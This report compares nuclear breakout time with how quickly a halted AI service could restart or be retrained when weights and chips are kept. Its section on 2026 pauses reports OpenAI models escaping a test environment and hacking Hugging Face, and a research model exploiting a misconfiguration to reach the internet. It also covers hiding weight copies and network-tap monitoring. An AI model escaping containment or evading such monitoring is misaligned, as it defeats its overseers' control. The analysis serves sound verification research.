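# Restart time and breakout time after a verified AI halt when model weights are retained

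## What breakout time means, and how it applies to an AI halt

Breakout time is how long a party to an agreement would need to reach a forbidden result, counting from the day it decides to cheat. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the forbidden result is usually enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It can also be applied to agreements about artificial intelligence. Suppose two rival countries agree to switch off their most capable AI services, and each confirms that the other has done so. Both keep the trained models on disk and the computer chips in their racks. How soon could one of them restart those services?

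No verified halt of this kind exists between states as of late November 2026. The United States and China talk about AI risks but have not agreed to stop anything. In September they announced what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) also include a channel for incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the countries to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

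Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for lasting human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*), and the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Nothing in these accounts involves inspectors or requires anyone to turn off a system.

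Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, is one proposed design for a verified pause. The economist Li Gan examines it in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on how long such agreements can last. In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters.

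### The nuclear calculation

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Centrifuges can raise that share to around 90%, which is weapons-grade. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), and a given centrifuge delivers a roughly fixed number of them per year. A breakout estimate therefore depends on how much uranium a state has, how far it has already enriched that uranium, and how much separative work its centrifuges can do per year.

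Say the state wants $P$ kilograms of product with a uranium-235 share of $x_P$. It feeds in $F$ kilograms at $x_F$ and throws away $T$ kilograms of waste at $x_T$. Conservation of mass gives

$$F = P\,\frac{x_P - x_T}{x_F - x_T}, \qquad T = F - P,$$

and the textbook formula for the separative work is

$$W = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Breakout time is then $W$ divided by the plant's yearly capacity. In this example, the target is 25 kg of uranium-235, the benchmark international inspectors use for one bomb. That amount is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. The plant has 5,000 simple centrifuges that each deliver one SWU a year.

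| Starting material | Uranium fed in | Separative work | Time for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | about 6,060 kg | about 5,360 SWU | about 13 months |
| Enriched to 5% | about 620 kg | about 1,070 SWU | about 11 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | about 49 kg | about 62 SWU | about 4.5 days |

(The waste holds 0.3%, 1% and 20% uranium-235 respectively. Other choices move the numbers somewhat.)

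The machines and the target are the same in every row, yet breakout time ranges from over a year to under a week. Nearly all the separative work is done at low enrichment levels. Once uranium reaches 60%, only about 1% of the work needed to get to 90% remains. The division leaves out the time to rearrange the plant for the new task, which could easily exceed four and a half days, so the bottom row is best read as "very soon".

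The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, did this calculation in reverse. They wanted Iran to stay at least one year from a bomb's worth of material during the deal's first decade, so that other governments would have time to notice and act, and they chose limits to match. Iran could operate roughly 5,000 first-generation centrifuges and keep at most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67%. The natural-uranium row shows roughly why limits like these give a breakout time of about a year. Some people now propose to set the permitted level of AI by breakout time as well.

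### What inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, plans its inspections around two measures. The 2022 edition of its Safeguards Glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". "Conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The agency has paired these with timeliness goals, which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes as target detection times for each category of material. Inspectors use these goals to decide how often to visit. The goals below come from the glossary's 2001 edition.

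| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 8 kg plutonium, 25 kg uranium-235 or 8 kg uranium-233 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
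| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 t natural or 20 t depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the 2022 edition, the timeliness part of an inspection goal is instead that the agency should be able to conclude that nobody abruptly diverted a significant quantity from a facility during the calendar year.

By the top row's figures, a state that took metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished parts about three weeks before the inspectors came back. The quantities are also partly a matter of choice. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as the minimum for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the lower number. The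 agency is already short of money, so the amount of material that triggers alarm depends partly on how much inspection governments will fund.

### Two objections, and Iran in 2026

Critics of breakout estimates usually start by pointing out that after enrichment, a state still has to make metal parts, assemble them with the rest of the device and have some means of delivering it. A breakout time of two months therefore doesn't mean a usable bomb in two months. The more of this work a state can do beforehand, the less reassuring the delay is. In estimating conversion times, the IAEA assumes the worst case, in which the facilities exist, the state has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and it has already built and tested all the non-nuclear components. Its estimates still exclude the time needed for transport to the conversion facility and for final assembly.

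The other objection seems more serious: the calculation uses only the machines and stocks that inspectors know about, and a state that wants a bomb may prefer to build it at a site they don't know about. Analysts call this "sneak-out". The IAEA allows for this in its planning. In the glossary's example of a route to a bomb, a state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it at a declared facility, and converts it to plutonium metal at an undeclared location.

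Sneak-out gets easier as the known stock gets closer to weapons grade. Suppose a state has a hidden plant with a capacity of 500 SWU a year, a tenth of that in the example above. The plant would need almost eleven years to produce one bomb's worth from natural uranium, but only about 45 days from 60% enriched uranium. A state that holds a nearly finished stock can therefore cheat with a small facility, which is harder for inspectors to find.

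Iran is a current example of both the breakout arithmetic and its limits. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Then Israel and the United States bombed the main sites. The IAEA stopped verification when the attacks began on 13 June and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month, according to Director General Rafael Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, a Persian version of which appears in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void that November. Iran has still not let inspectors into the bombed facilities, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear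 sites*.

The IAEA's knowledge of Iran's uranium is mostly historical. It has figures of 440.9 kg for the highly enriched stock and 8,599.6 kg for the less enriched uranium, but it can't say where either stock is or what condition it is in. The highly enriched stock is the greater concern because Iran had enriched it to as much as 60%, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). By the arithmetic above, 440.9 kg at 60% would be enough for about nine bombs. Grossi wrote that inspectors lost continuity of knowledge of this stock more than a year ago, and that the agency cannot conclude that Iran has diverted nothing. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, correctly stresses that the report does not prove any diversion.

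Inspectors have visited the Bushehr power plant since the war, once according to JNS and twice in three months according to The Business Times. But Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, so inspectors learn little there about the stock that matters for breakout time.

Iran may also have a sneak-out site. It told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the June 2025 war, but inspectors have never been inside. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). An analyst estimating Iran's breakout time today therefore has the formula and a stock figure from before the bombing, but no verified value for anything else. Such estimates go out of date very quickly once inspectors leave, and there is no reason to expect an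 AI agreement to avoid this problem.

### Weights, training, inference and chips

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. In training, computers process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model performs well. Training is expensive, and developers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, which leaves the weights unchanged. A single running copy, called a replica, needs only one server or a small group of them, but a service with millions of users needs many replicas.

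Training and inference both run on AI chips, which do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Gan uses "compute" to mean the chips, data centres and electricity together, and divides it between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. All three use the same chips, so chips that stop serving customers during a halt are free for other work. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers. A cheater with no customers could therefore nearly double its compute for capability research without acquiring new chips.

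### Three clocks for the same halt

Now return to the two countries, and suppose their halt covers both inference on the leading models and the training of new ones. "How long is the breakout time?" has no answer until somebody says what the forbidden result is. There are at least three candidates:

- Restart time runs until the halted service is operating again at some stated scale.
- Retraining time applies when the weights are gone, and runs until the country has trained an equivalent model.
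- Advance time runs until the country has a model stronger than any that existed at the halt.

The weaker of the two countries was six months behind when the halt began. In this illustration, which uses round numbers, it has 100,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second. In a real training run, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so we assume they reach 40% of that speed. The country's best model took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train.

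For the restart, assume one day. The weights are on disk, the chips are in place, and staff have to power up servers, load the file and check that it works. (A day is a placeholder here, and a country that wanted only a few replicas might need much less.)

For retraining, divide the total work by the rate at which the chips do it:

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 1.25 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 145 \text{ days}.$$

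The advance clock is harder, because nobody knows how much work an unbuilt model will take. Gan offers a way to get a number, at least inside a scenario. In his model, capability $F$ grows at the rate

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon},$$

where $K$ is installed compute, $x$ is the share of it that goes to capability research, and $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of that research, which rises as models improve and start to help. Gan sets $\varepsilon$ to one half, so four times the research compute gives only twice the pace. A country that is behind has its own research plus a second source of progress, diffusion: knowledge developed at the leading frontier that reaches it anyway. Diffusion closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month.

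With these settings, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes twice the lag because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, and there is less to gain from diffusion as the gap closes. Any progress after that gives the follower a stronger model than any the halt left in existence, so 12 months is a reasonable estimate of its advance time.

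So the same country under the same halt is one day, five months or a year from breaking out. These figures also change while everyone complies. Gan assumes that countries keep installing chips during a pause and that total compute doubles every six months, which gives them 16 times as much after two years.

| Clock | At the start of the halt | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 1 day | 1 day |
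| Retraining | 145 days | 9 days |
| Advance | 12 months | 5.7 months |

The advance figures are Gan's. The nine days come from dividing 145 by 16, which is too optimistic for the cheater because a training run does not spread neatly over 16 times as many chips, and preparing the data and testing the result also take time. More chips would still shorten a repeat of a known training run a lot, since chips are mostly what limits it. Getting past the frontier takes new research, where extra compute has diminishing returns, and diffusion doesn't speed up at all when the follower has more chips. Unless the agreement defines a restart as a much larger service than before, restart time hardly changes, because total compute doesn't limit it.

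If an agreement doesn't also cap chips, a breakout time that is comfortable at signing can become too short without anyone cheating. A cap would slow or stop this. The 2015 Iran deal addressed the same problem by limiting centrifuges as well as uranium.

Gan presents his numbers for the advance clock as a scenario and says they are not estimates of what any country can do. The pause in his model also leaves existing AI systems in use. A halt that switched them off would probably cut some of the diffusion too, since a follower could no longer study the leader's products, and 12 months might then be too short. But in the same model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

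The leader's own advance time is even less clear. The leader already has the best model, so even a slightly improved version is "stronger than any that existed at the halt", and the leader might produce one in weeks. The definition is therefore useless unless the agreement says how much stronger the new model must be. Gan handles this by assuming a fixed window of 12 months for a breakout by the leader.

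### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear safeguards depend on uranium being a physical stock. Inspectors compare the records with what they can weigh and count, and a theft shows up as a shortfall. Most of the concealment methods the IAEA lists are ways to hide a shortfall, such as falsifying records, using dummy fuel assemblies, or borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. Copying model weights creates no shortfall, because the original file remains unchanged. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. One copy is as useful for restarting as a thousand, so a cheater doesn't have to accumulate weights gradually, as they might a significant quantity of uranium.

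Chips are a better match for the nuclear case. Like centrifuges, they have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered, and inspectors can count them. An AI agreement that borrows from nuclear safeguards should probably count machines and not expect much from counting material. But sneak-out is a risk with chips too. A country with a nearly finished uranium stock needs only a small hidden plant, and a country with finished weights needs only a small hidden data centre to run some replicas. It would need a far bigger one to retrain the model.

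AI models also help to build better AI models. In Gan's scenario, research with the same compute is ten times as productive at the end of the modelled period as at the beginning. Development at full speed takes 18 months and reaches the halfway point only after about 15. Enrichment gets easier towards the end too, as the earlier table showed, but that is because most of the uranium-238 has already been removed, which leaves less to process. Enriched uranium does not speed up the centrifuges, so a second bomb's worth takes as long as the first from the same starting material.

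A country that secretly restarts its old model can use it to help develop the next one, so violating the ban on inference also shortens the advance time. An estimate that treats restart time and advance time separately will therefore be too long. The size of the error is hard to estimate because it depends on how useful the halted model was for research.

The biggest difference is the starting point. In Iran's case, breakout time is how long the country would need to produce enough material for a first bomb. Iran has never built a bomb and can't be certain that its design would work. The parties to an AI halt had already built their models and were running them for customers when the halt began. Their engineers know the models' faults, and the surrounding software works. North Korea's reactor, which the country froze under an agreement and kept, is a closer parallel than anything in Iran's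 programme.

The IAEA term closest to restart time is conversion time, which assumes that the facilities exist, the staff have rehearsed, and only the last steps remain. The agency puts this at 7 to 10 days for material already in metal form. For a halted AI service, the last steps are powering up the servers, loading the weights, checking the output, and adding replicas until the service reaches the scale the agreement forbids.

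## Timing a restart when weights and hardware stay in place

Published measurements suggest that a country with its weights and chips in place could restart a halted service in under an hour if the servers are still on. If the operator has mothballed the site and let its staff go, restarting the service could take months. These figures are for inference; training jobs start up differently, so a halt on training needs a separate estimate.

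This section times the restart of an example model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill a 1.05 TB file. A server with eight 192 GB chips has 1,536 GB of chip memory, enough to hold the whole model and leave 486 GB for the requests it is handling. Each server therefore runs one replica. Before the halt, the service ran 10,000 replicas on 80,000 chips. The country has 100,000 chips, so it has 2,500 spare servers.

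### From the decision to working servers

Restart time includes carrying out the order to restart, but not the months a government may spend arguing about whether to cheat. Someone has to tell the operators, and if the developer encrypted the weights, someone has to supply the key. This might take minutes if the state had planned for it, or a day or more if the state wanted secrecy, because it would involve few people and each would have more to do. Both figures are estimates.

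If the servers are off, the next step is to restore power. Each chip, with its share of the server, network and cooling, might draw 1.5 kW, which makes 12 kW per server and 120 MW for the whole service. Suddenly adding 120 MW of load could disturb the local grid, so the operator would probably agree a schedule with the power company. At an assumed 10 MW per hour, the last server would get power after 12 hours. The cooling has to run first, because chips under load overheat quickly without it. A reasonable estimate for starting the pumps and checking for leaks is one hour if the building has been shut down for a few weeks.

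Staff then boot and test the servers. Each server might need 15 minutes to boot and up to an hour for tests of its chips and memory, but thousands of servers can do this at the same time. Some servers won't work, but the replicas don't depend on each other, so if 2% of the servers fail, the service loses only 2% of its capacity. In this example, the spares would cover a failure rate of up to 20%.

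On the night of 9 June 2025, a routine operating system update disconnected a significant number of OpenAI's AI servers from the network. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its engineers were alerted immediately and had to reinstall the system software on the affected machines. The update began at 11:36 p.m., and the worst period ran from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m., with error rates for ChatGPT users peaking at about 35%. Service was degraded for most of the night even though the company had power, staff on call and strong reason to hurry. A planned restart with tested software might well go faster, since OpenAI's engineers also had to find the fault while serving the remaining traffic.

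### Copying the weights to 10,000 servers

Each working server now needs the file. Over a network link of 12.5 GB/s, 1.05 TB takes 84 seconds. If one server had to send it to all the others in turn, the job would last 9.7 days. But every server that has the file can pass it on, so the number of copies doubles with each round. For $N$ replicas, a file of size $S$ and links of speed $B$, the time is

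$$T = \lceil \log_2 N \rceil \times \frac{S}{B} = 14 \times 84 \text{ seconds} \approx 20 \text{ minutes}.$$

Thirteen rounds give 8,192 copies, which is slightly too few, and the fourteenth supplies the rest.

An operator can distribute the file faster by cutting it into pieces and arranging the servers in a chain, with each server passing on a piece as soon as it arrives. With pieces of 0.1 GB, the last of the 10,000 servers finishes about 80 seconds after the first one to receive the file, so the whole transfer takes under three minutes. Operators would not rely on a single chain that long, because one broken server would cut off every server behind it. Many shorter chains would avoid most of that risk.

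Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a chain in *FlashBoot*, inside a single rack of Nvidia chips, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters. When eight servers copied from one source, they shared its output, and each received about 104 GB/s per chip, compared with 825 GB/s for a single reader. In the chain, each server read from a different neighbour at nearly full speed, and the whole group had its weights in about 0.32 seconds, compared with 87 seconds for an existing method. The rack's links are far faster than 12.5 GB/s and only work within the rack, so the same time can't be expected for 10,000 servers. The experiment still supports the idea that the pattern of copying matters at least as much as the speed of the links.

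Copying also takes longer in practice than data size divided by network speed. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends 260 GB of new weights from training chips to inference servers after every training step. The network needs about 0.7 seconds per receiving server to carry that much data, but the transfers averaged 18.6 seconds in live runs. Most of the extra time is spent gathering the weights from many chips, converting them and loading them onto the servers. With the same overhead per gigabyte, each 84-second round in the example would take 156 seconds, and all 14 would take about 36 minutes.

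That is probably too pessimistic, because a halted service's file is already in its finished format. Engineers can also remove much of the overhead. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports moving the weights of models with up to a trillion parameters from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in 1.3 seconds. Existing frameworks, which collect all the weights on one training chip and send them out from there, can take tens to hundreds of seconds. In the faster design, each training chip sends its share directly to the inference chips that need it.

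A service that left the model weights on each server's own drive can restart without copying them there again. If an agreement made both sides wipe those drives but let them keep a master copy, restarting would therefore take only about 20 minutes longer.

### Loading, warming up and letting users in

A cold start is the launch of a model on a server that isn't already running it. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured cold starts of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds at around 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion. Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest models tested, takes up roughly 0.8 TB, so five minutes is a reasonable estimate for the 1.05 TB example, though perhaps slightly low.

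They also timed each stage of starting a 30-billion-parameter model in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Launching the program's processes took 26 seconds, setting up the model and loading its weights took 58, and final preparations took 23. Loading is slow because the standard software moves the weights as tens of thousands of separate blocks. Zhu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 45 to 67 seconds to load even when its weights were already in the server's main memory, although the connection to the chips could have transferred them in about 1.2 seconds.

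The AI chips are idle for much of a cold start. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) measured a startup time of 20.32 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model in vLLM. They divided the startup into six steps and found that the server's CPU limited the speed of the first four. They also found that startup time varied more than fourfold between vLLM versions released over a year and a half. Faster AI chips would therefore do little to shorten a restart, but better software could shorten it a lot, and inspectors who only count chips would not detect that improvement.

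During warm-up, the software records the series of operations that the chips will repeat for every piece of output. The processor can then launch the whole series at once, which makes the model noticeably faster. In *Foundry*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cut the initialisation of a 235-billion-parameter model from 10 minutes to 3.9 seconds by making and storing these recordings in advance. Yuan and colleagues measured half that 10-minute baseline for larger models, so the baseline varies a great deal between set-ups.

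Preparing the recordings takes only one chip, even for a model that will run on many. A cheater could prepare them secretly during the halt, before restart time begins. A cheater who hadn't done so could restart without them and accept slower answers at first.

Routing requests adds little to each replica's restart time. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes cutting the cold start of a 7-billion-parameter model by 78%, to 16.0 seconds. Routing the request, getting the server ready and producing the first piece of output take 3.6 of those seconds. A company reopening a public service would probably let users back over some minutes or hours to avoid a rush, but a government secretly restarting a model for its own analysts would have no public users to let back in.

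If the servers are already on, the 20-minute copy and the five-minute cold start together bring the service back to full scale in 25 minutes. The replica that holds the original file is answering requests after five minutes, but only about 1% of the service is back after 15. That rises to 10% at 19 minutes, 41% at 22 and 82% at 23. Because the number of copies keeps doubling, nearly all the capacity arrives in the last six minutes. *λScale* (2025) describes how groups of servers can provide some of it earlier by answering requests together while the weights are still arriving.

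### What makes a large restart slower

The estimate of 25 minutes is for a restart in which everything works and the operator uses a good method. One way to copy a running model is directly from chip to chip. The chips must first set up a communication group, which took 10 to 110 seconds in measurements by Zhu and colleagues. The existing software they tested repeats this set-up for each new copy, one after another, so for 10,000 copies the set-up alone would take between 28 hours and almost 13 days. If the number of copies doubled each round and each round needed only one set-up, this would add 2 to 26 minutes. Ordinary file copying between drives doesn't need this set-up.

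Anything that thousands of servers fetch from a single place causes a similar queue. At ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, each machine first loads a software package of 25 to 40 GB, according to *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025). The package is far smaller than the weights, but 10,000 servers drawing 30 GB each from a single store that supplies 12.5 GB/s would still need 6.7 hours. An operator who had planned the restart would spread the package from server to server too, or leave it in place during the halt.

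Replicas that start simultaneously can also slow each other down. When Yuan and colleagues launched up to eight replicas of a small model on the same server, startup took longer as the number of replicas rose, mainly because the processes competed for storage and memory. Replicas that each fill a whole server, as in the example, would compete less.

Changes since the halt can also delay a restart. Security certificates expire, somebody updates a driver, and the only engineer who knew about a workaround takes another job. There is no good way to estimate this delay in advance, but it probably explains more of the difference between a 25-minute restart and one that takes all night than the speed of any link does. The delay grows the longer the halt lasts. A country that keeps running permitted models on the same kind of server will have much less of this trouble, because its staff go through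 the same steps every day.

### Restarting a training run

A training run is harder to restart than a service, because its machines work on one job together and the slowest holds up the rest. If each of 1,440 machines has a 0.1% chance of failing at startup, the chance that all of them start is only 24%, so operators need spares and several attempts.

AI developers get plenty of practice restarting training jobs. Li and colleagues report that one job at ByteDance, on 4,864 chips, went through 26 full startups within 21 hours. They also give times for each stage of two larger or more complicated jobs.

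| Stage | Language model on 11,520 chips | Multimodal model on 384 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Launching the processes | 21 s | 10 s |
| Setting up the model | 41 s | 22 s |
| Loading the saved state of the run | 3 min 13 s | 10 min 12 s |
| Preparing the training data | 18.5 s | 5 min 17 s |
| Total | about 4.5 min | about 16 min |

The larger job started faster because it had much less saved state to read. Across more than 28,000 jobs in one week, those on more than 100 chips typically took six or seven minutes from submission to the start of training, and some took 15 or more. If the machines are on and the saved state is intact, startup time therefore gives a halt on training almost no protection. Startup time does not include the further training needed to produce anything useful.

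### Three starting states

The condition of the site at the moment of the decision makes far more difference than any of the software. There are three cases worth separating:

- The servers are idle but powered, the network is up and the staff are at work.
- The operator has switched the servers off but left everything in place, and has kept the staff.
- The operator has mothballed the site. Technicians have drained the cooling loops and disconnected the power equipment, and most of the staff have gone elsewhere.

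For the idle site, the lower figures below come from the calculated copying time and the measured cold start, while the upper figures allow for an outage like OpenAI's in June 2025. For the powered-down site, the lower figures assume that power increases by 10 MW each hour, checks take about an hour and the software takes half an hour. The upper figures allow for a slower power company, leaks and failed parts. All figures in the last column are estimates unsupported by measurements.

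| Share of the 10,000 replicas running | Idle but powered | Powered down in place | Mothballed, staff dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First replica | 5–15 minutes | 1–6 hours | 12 hours–1 week |
| 10% | 19 minutes–2 hours | 3–24 hours | 1–6 weeks |
| 50% | 23 minutes–6 hours | 8 hours–3 days | 3–12 weeks |
| 90% | 25 minutes–12 hours | 12 hours–1 week | 6 weeks–6 months |

Mothballing would add so much time mostly because the operator has to find electricians, cooling technicians and network engineers and bring them back on site to inspect equipment that nobody has run for a long time. Backup batteries may need replacing, and the power company may have promised the capacity to another customer. Restarting a mothballed site is still quicker than building a new data centre, and a state willing to pay any price or give orders could bring the time closer to the bottom of the range.

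The estimate for the first replica is the most worrying. A single server draws about 12 kW in this example, which a workshop or small office building could supply. To run a handful of replicas, a cheater can carry a few servers out of the mothballed hall, provide some cooling and load the weights. Mothballing therefore delays a restart at the old scale by weeks or months, but a small restart by perhaps a few days.

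Staff dispersal may also delay a restart less than expected, because engineers who leave a halted service will often go on to run permitted AI services or other large computer systems. A state that wants to be able to restart can make sure they do such work, and can keep their contact details.

### What set the pace of return in 2026

Several AI systems stopped and restarted in 2026. None of these cases involved cheating on an agreement, and the companies kept their weights and hardware. The cases give some idea of how the time a restart takes technically compares with the time people spend deciding and fixing things.

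The clearest case is the suspension and return of Claude Fable 5, which the US developer Anthropic describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released the model on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to block foreign nationals immediately but could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own services the next day.

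Anthropic used the interval to review the Amazon report with the government and to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks the behaviour in question. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the company did not change the core model and that access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft was still being restored on 4 July. The German broadcaster DW also reported that the controls had been lifted and that Anthropic planned to reopen Fable 5 worldwide the following day.

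Users went without Fable 5 for 19 days, and at most about one of those days came after permission to return. That day is better treated as a loose upper limit on how long it takes to reopen a service to the public when the site is fully operating. It does not measure a cold restart, because Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations, with government approval dated 26 June, so the shared model was running somewhere before Fable 5 reopened. The company's other models had also stayed in service throughout.

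OpenAI's stoppages mainly concerned reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities added to the concern. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, staff secured the research environments and extended monitoring.

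The company had also paused some internal inference immediately after the attack, namely research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited and more secure way to execute code "fairly quickly", then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. Many were still paused on 18 August. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was also still paused then, while staff ran smaller tests of the models' behaviour and the safeguards. That run went ahead on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

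Anthropic also stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause shows that OpenAI's experience was not unique, but "several weeks" is too vague to use in an estimate.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Reinforcement learning and internal inference on the company's frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same date. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They found routes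 out through previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, and staff closed these before training resumed. OpenAI published its own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, 22 days after the restart.

| What stopped | Time stopped | What had to happen before it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, for all users | 12 June–1 July | The US government lifted its controls, and Anthropic added a classifier |
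| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, before 18 August | Staff secured research environments and extended monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs tested model behaviour and safeguards |
| OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning and internal inference | 20 September–1 October | Agents searched for escape routes, and staff closed them |

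OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days, more than two thousand times as long as the six or seven minutes that a large ByteDance training job usually needs to start. OpenAI's chips and clusters differ from ByteDance's, but no plausible difference in startup speed would close that gap. The time went to deciding and repairing. The published accounts don't give separate times for the two, and in practice they overlap, since managers wait for test results before they decide.

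A cheater could leave out most of this work. A government breaking an agreement would not need its own export licence, and it may accept a model with known security holes. It would also save computing power by skipping monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, so fully monitoring 10,000 replicas would take as much compute as running another 2,000. The company pauses are thus a reasonable guide to how long a careful developer takes to restart after a halt ends lawfully. A better estimate for a violation is the technical restart time for the state the site was in, plus the time needed to pass on the order.

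## Whether deleting the weights makes a halt harder to reverse

A country that destroyed every copy of a halted model would probably need months to restore the service, because it would have to train the model again. If it kept a copy, it might need less than an hour. But nobody can prove that no copy exists. We therefore need to work out what inspectors can confirm about a deletion and how much delay a genuine deletion would add.

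### Hidden copies

The example model from the previous section takes up 1.05 TB. A portable drive that writes 1 GB per second can store a copy in about 18 minutes, leaving the original file unchanged. Storing each of the copy's parameters in half a byte instead of a whole one would halve its size and the time needed to write it, but would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

Unlike a thief, a government that plans to cheat with its developer's help would not have to get past the developer's security. It can copy the weights before it signs an agreement, when no inspectors are present. Even if copying took a month, the negotiations would probably leave enough time.

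A company that sincerely wants to delete a model also has many files to find. There may be copies on server drives, in backups and with cloud providers, as well as versions adapted for particular customers. Training runs also save their state at intervals, and a state saved 90% of the way through a run is nearly as useful as the finished weights, since only a tenth of the training remains.

Inspectors can make later copying harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes network taps on every wire between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap computes hashes, or short fingerprints, of the data passing through. An auditor can later demand the data behind a hash and have a secure facility check it. A gateway device removes hidden signals that this check would miss.

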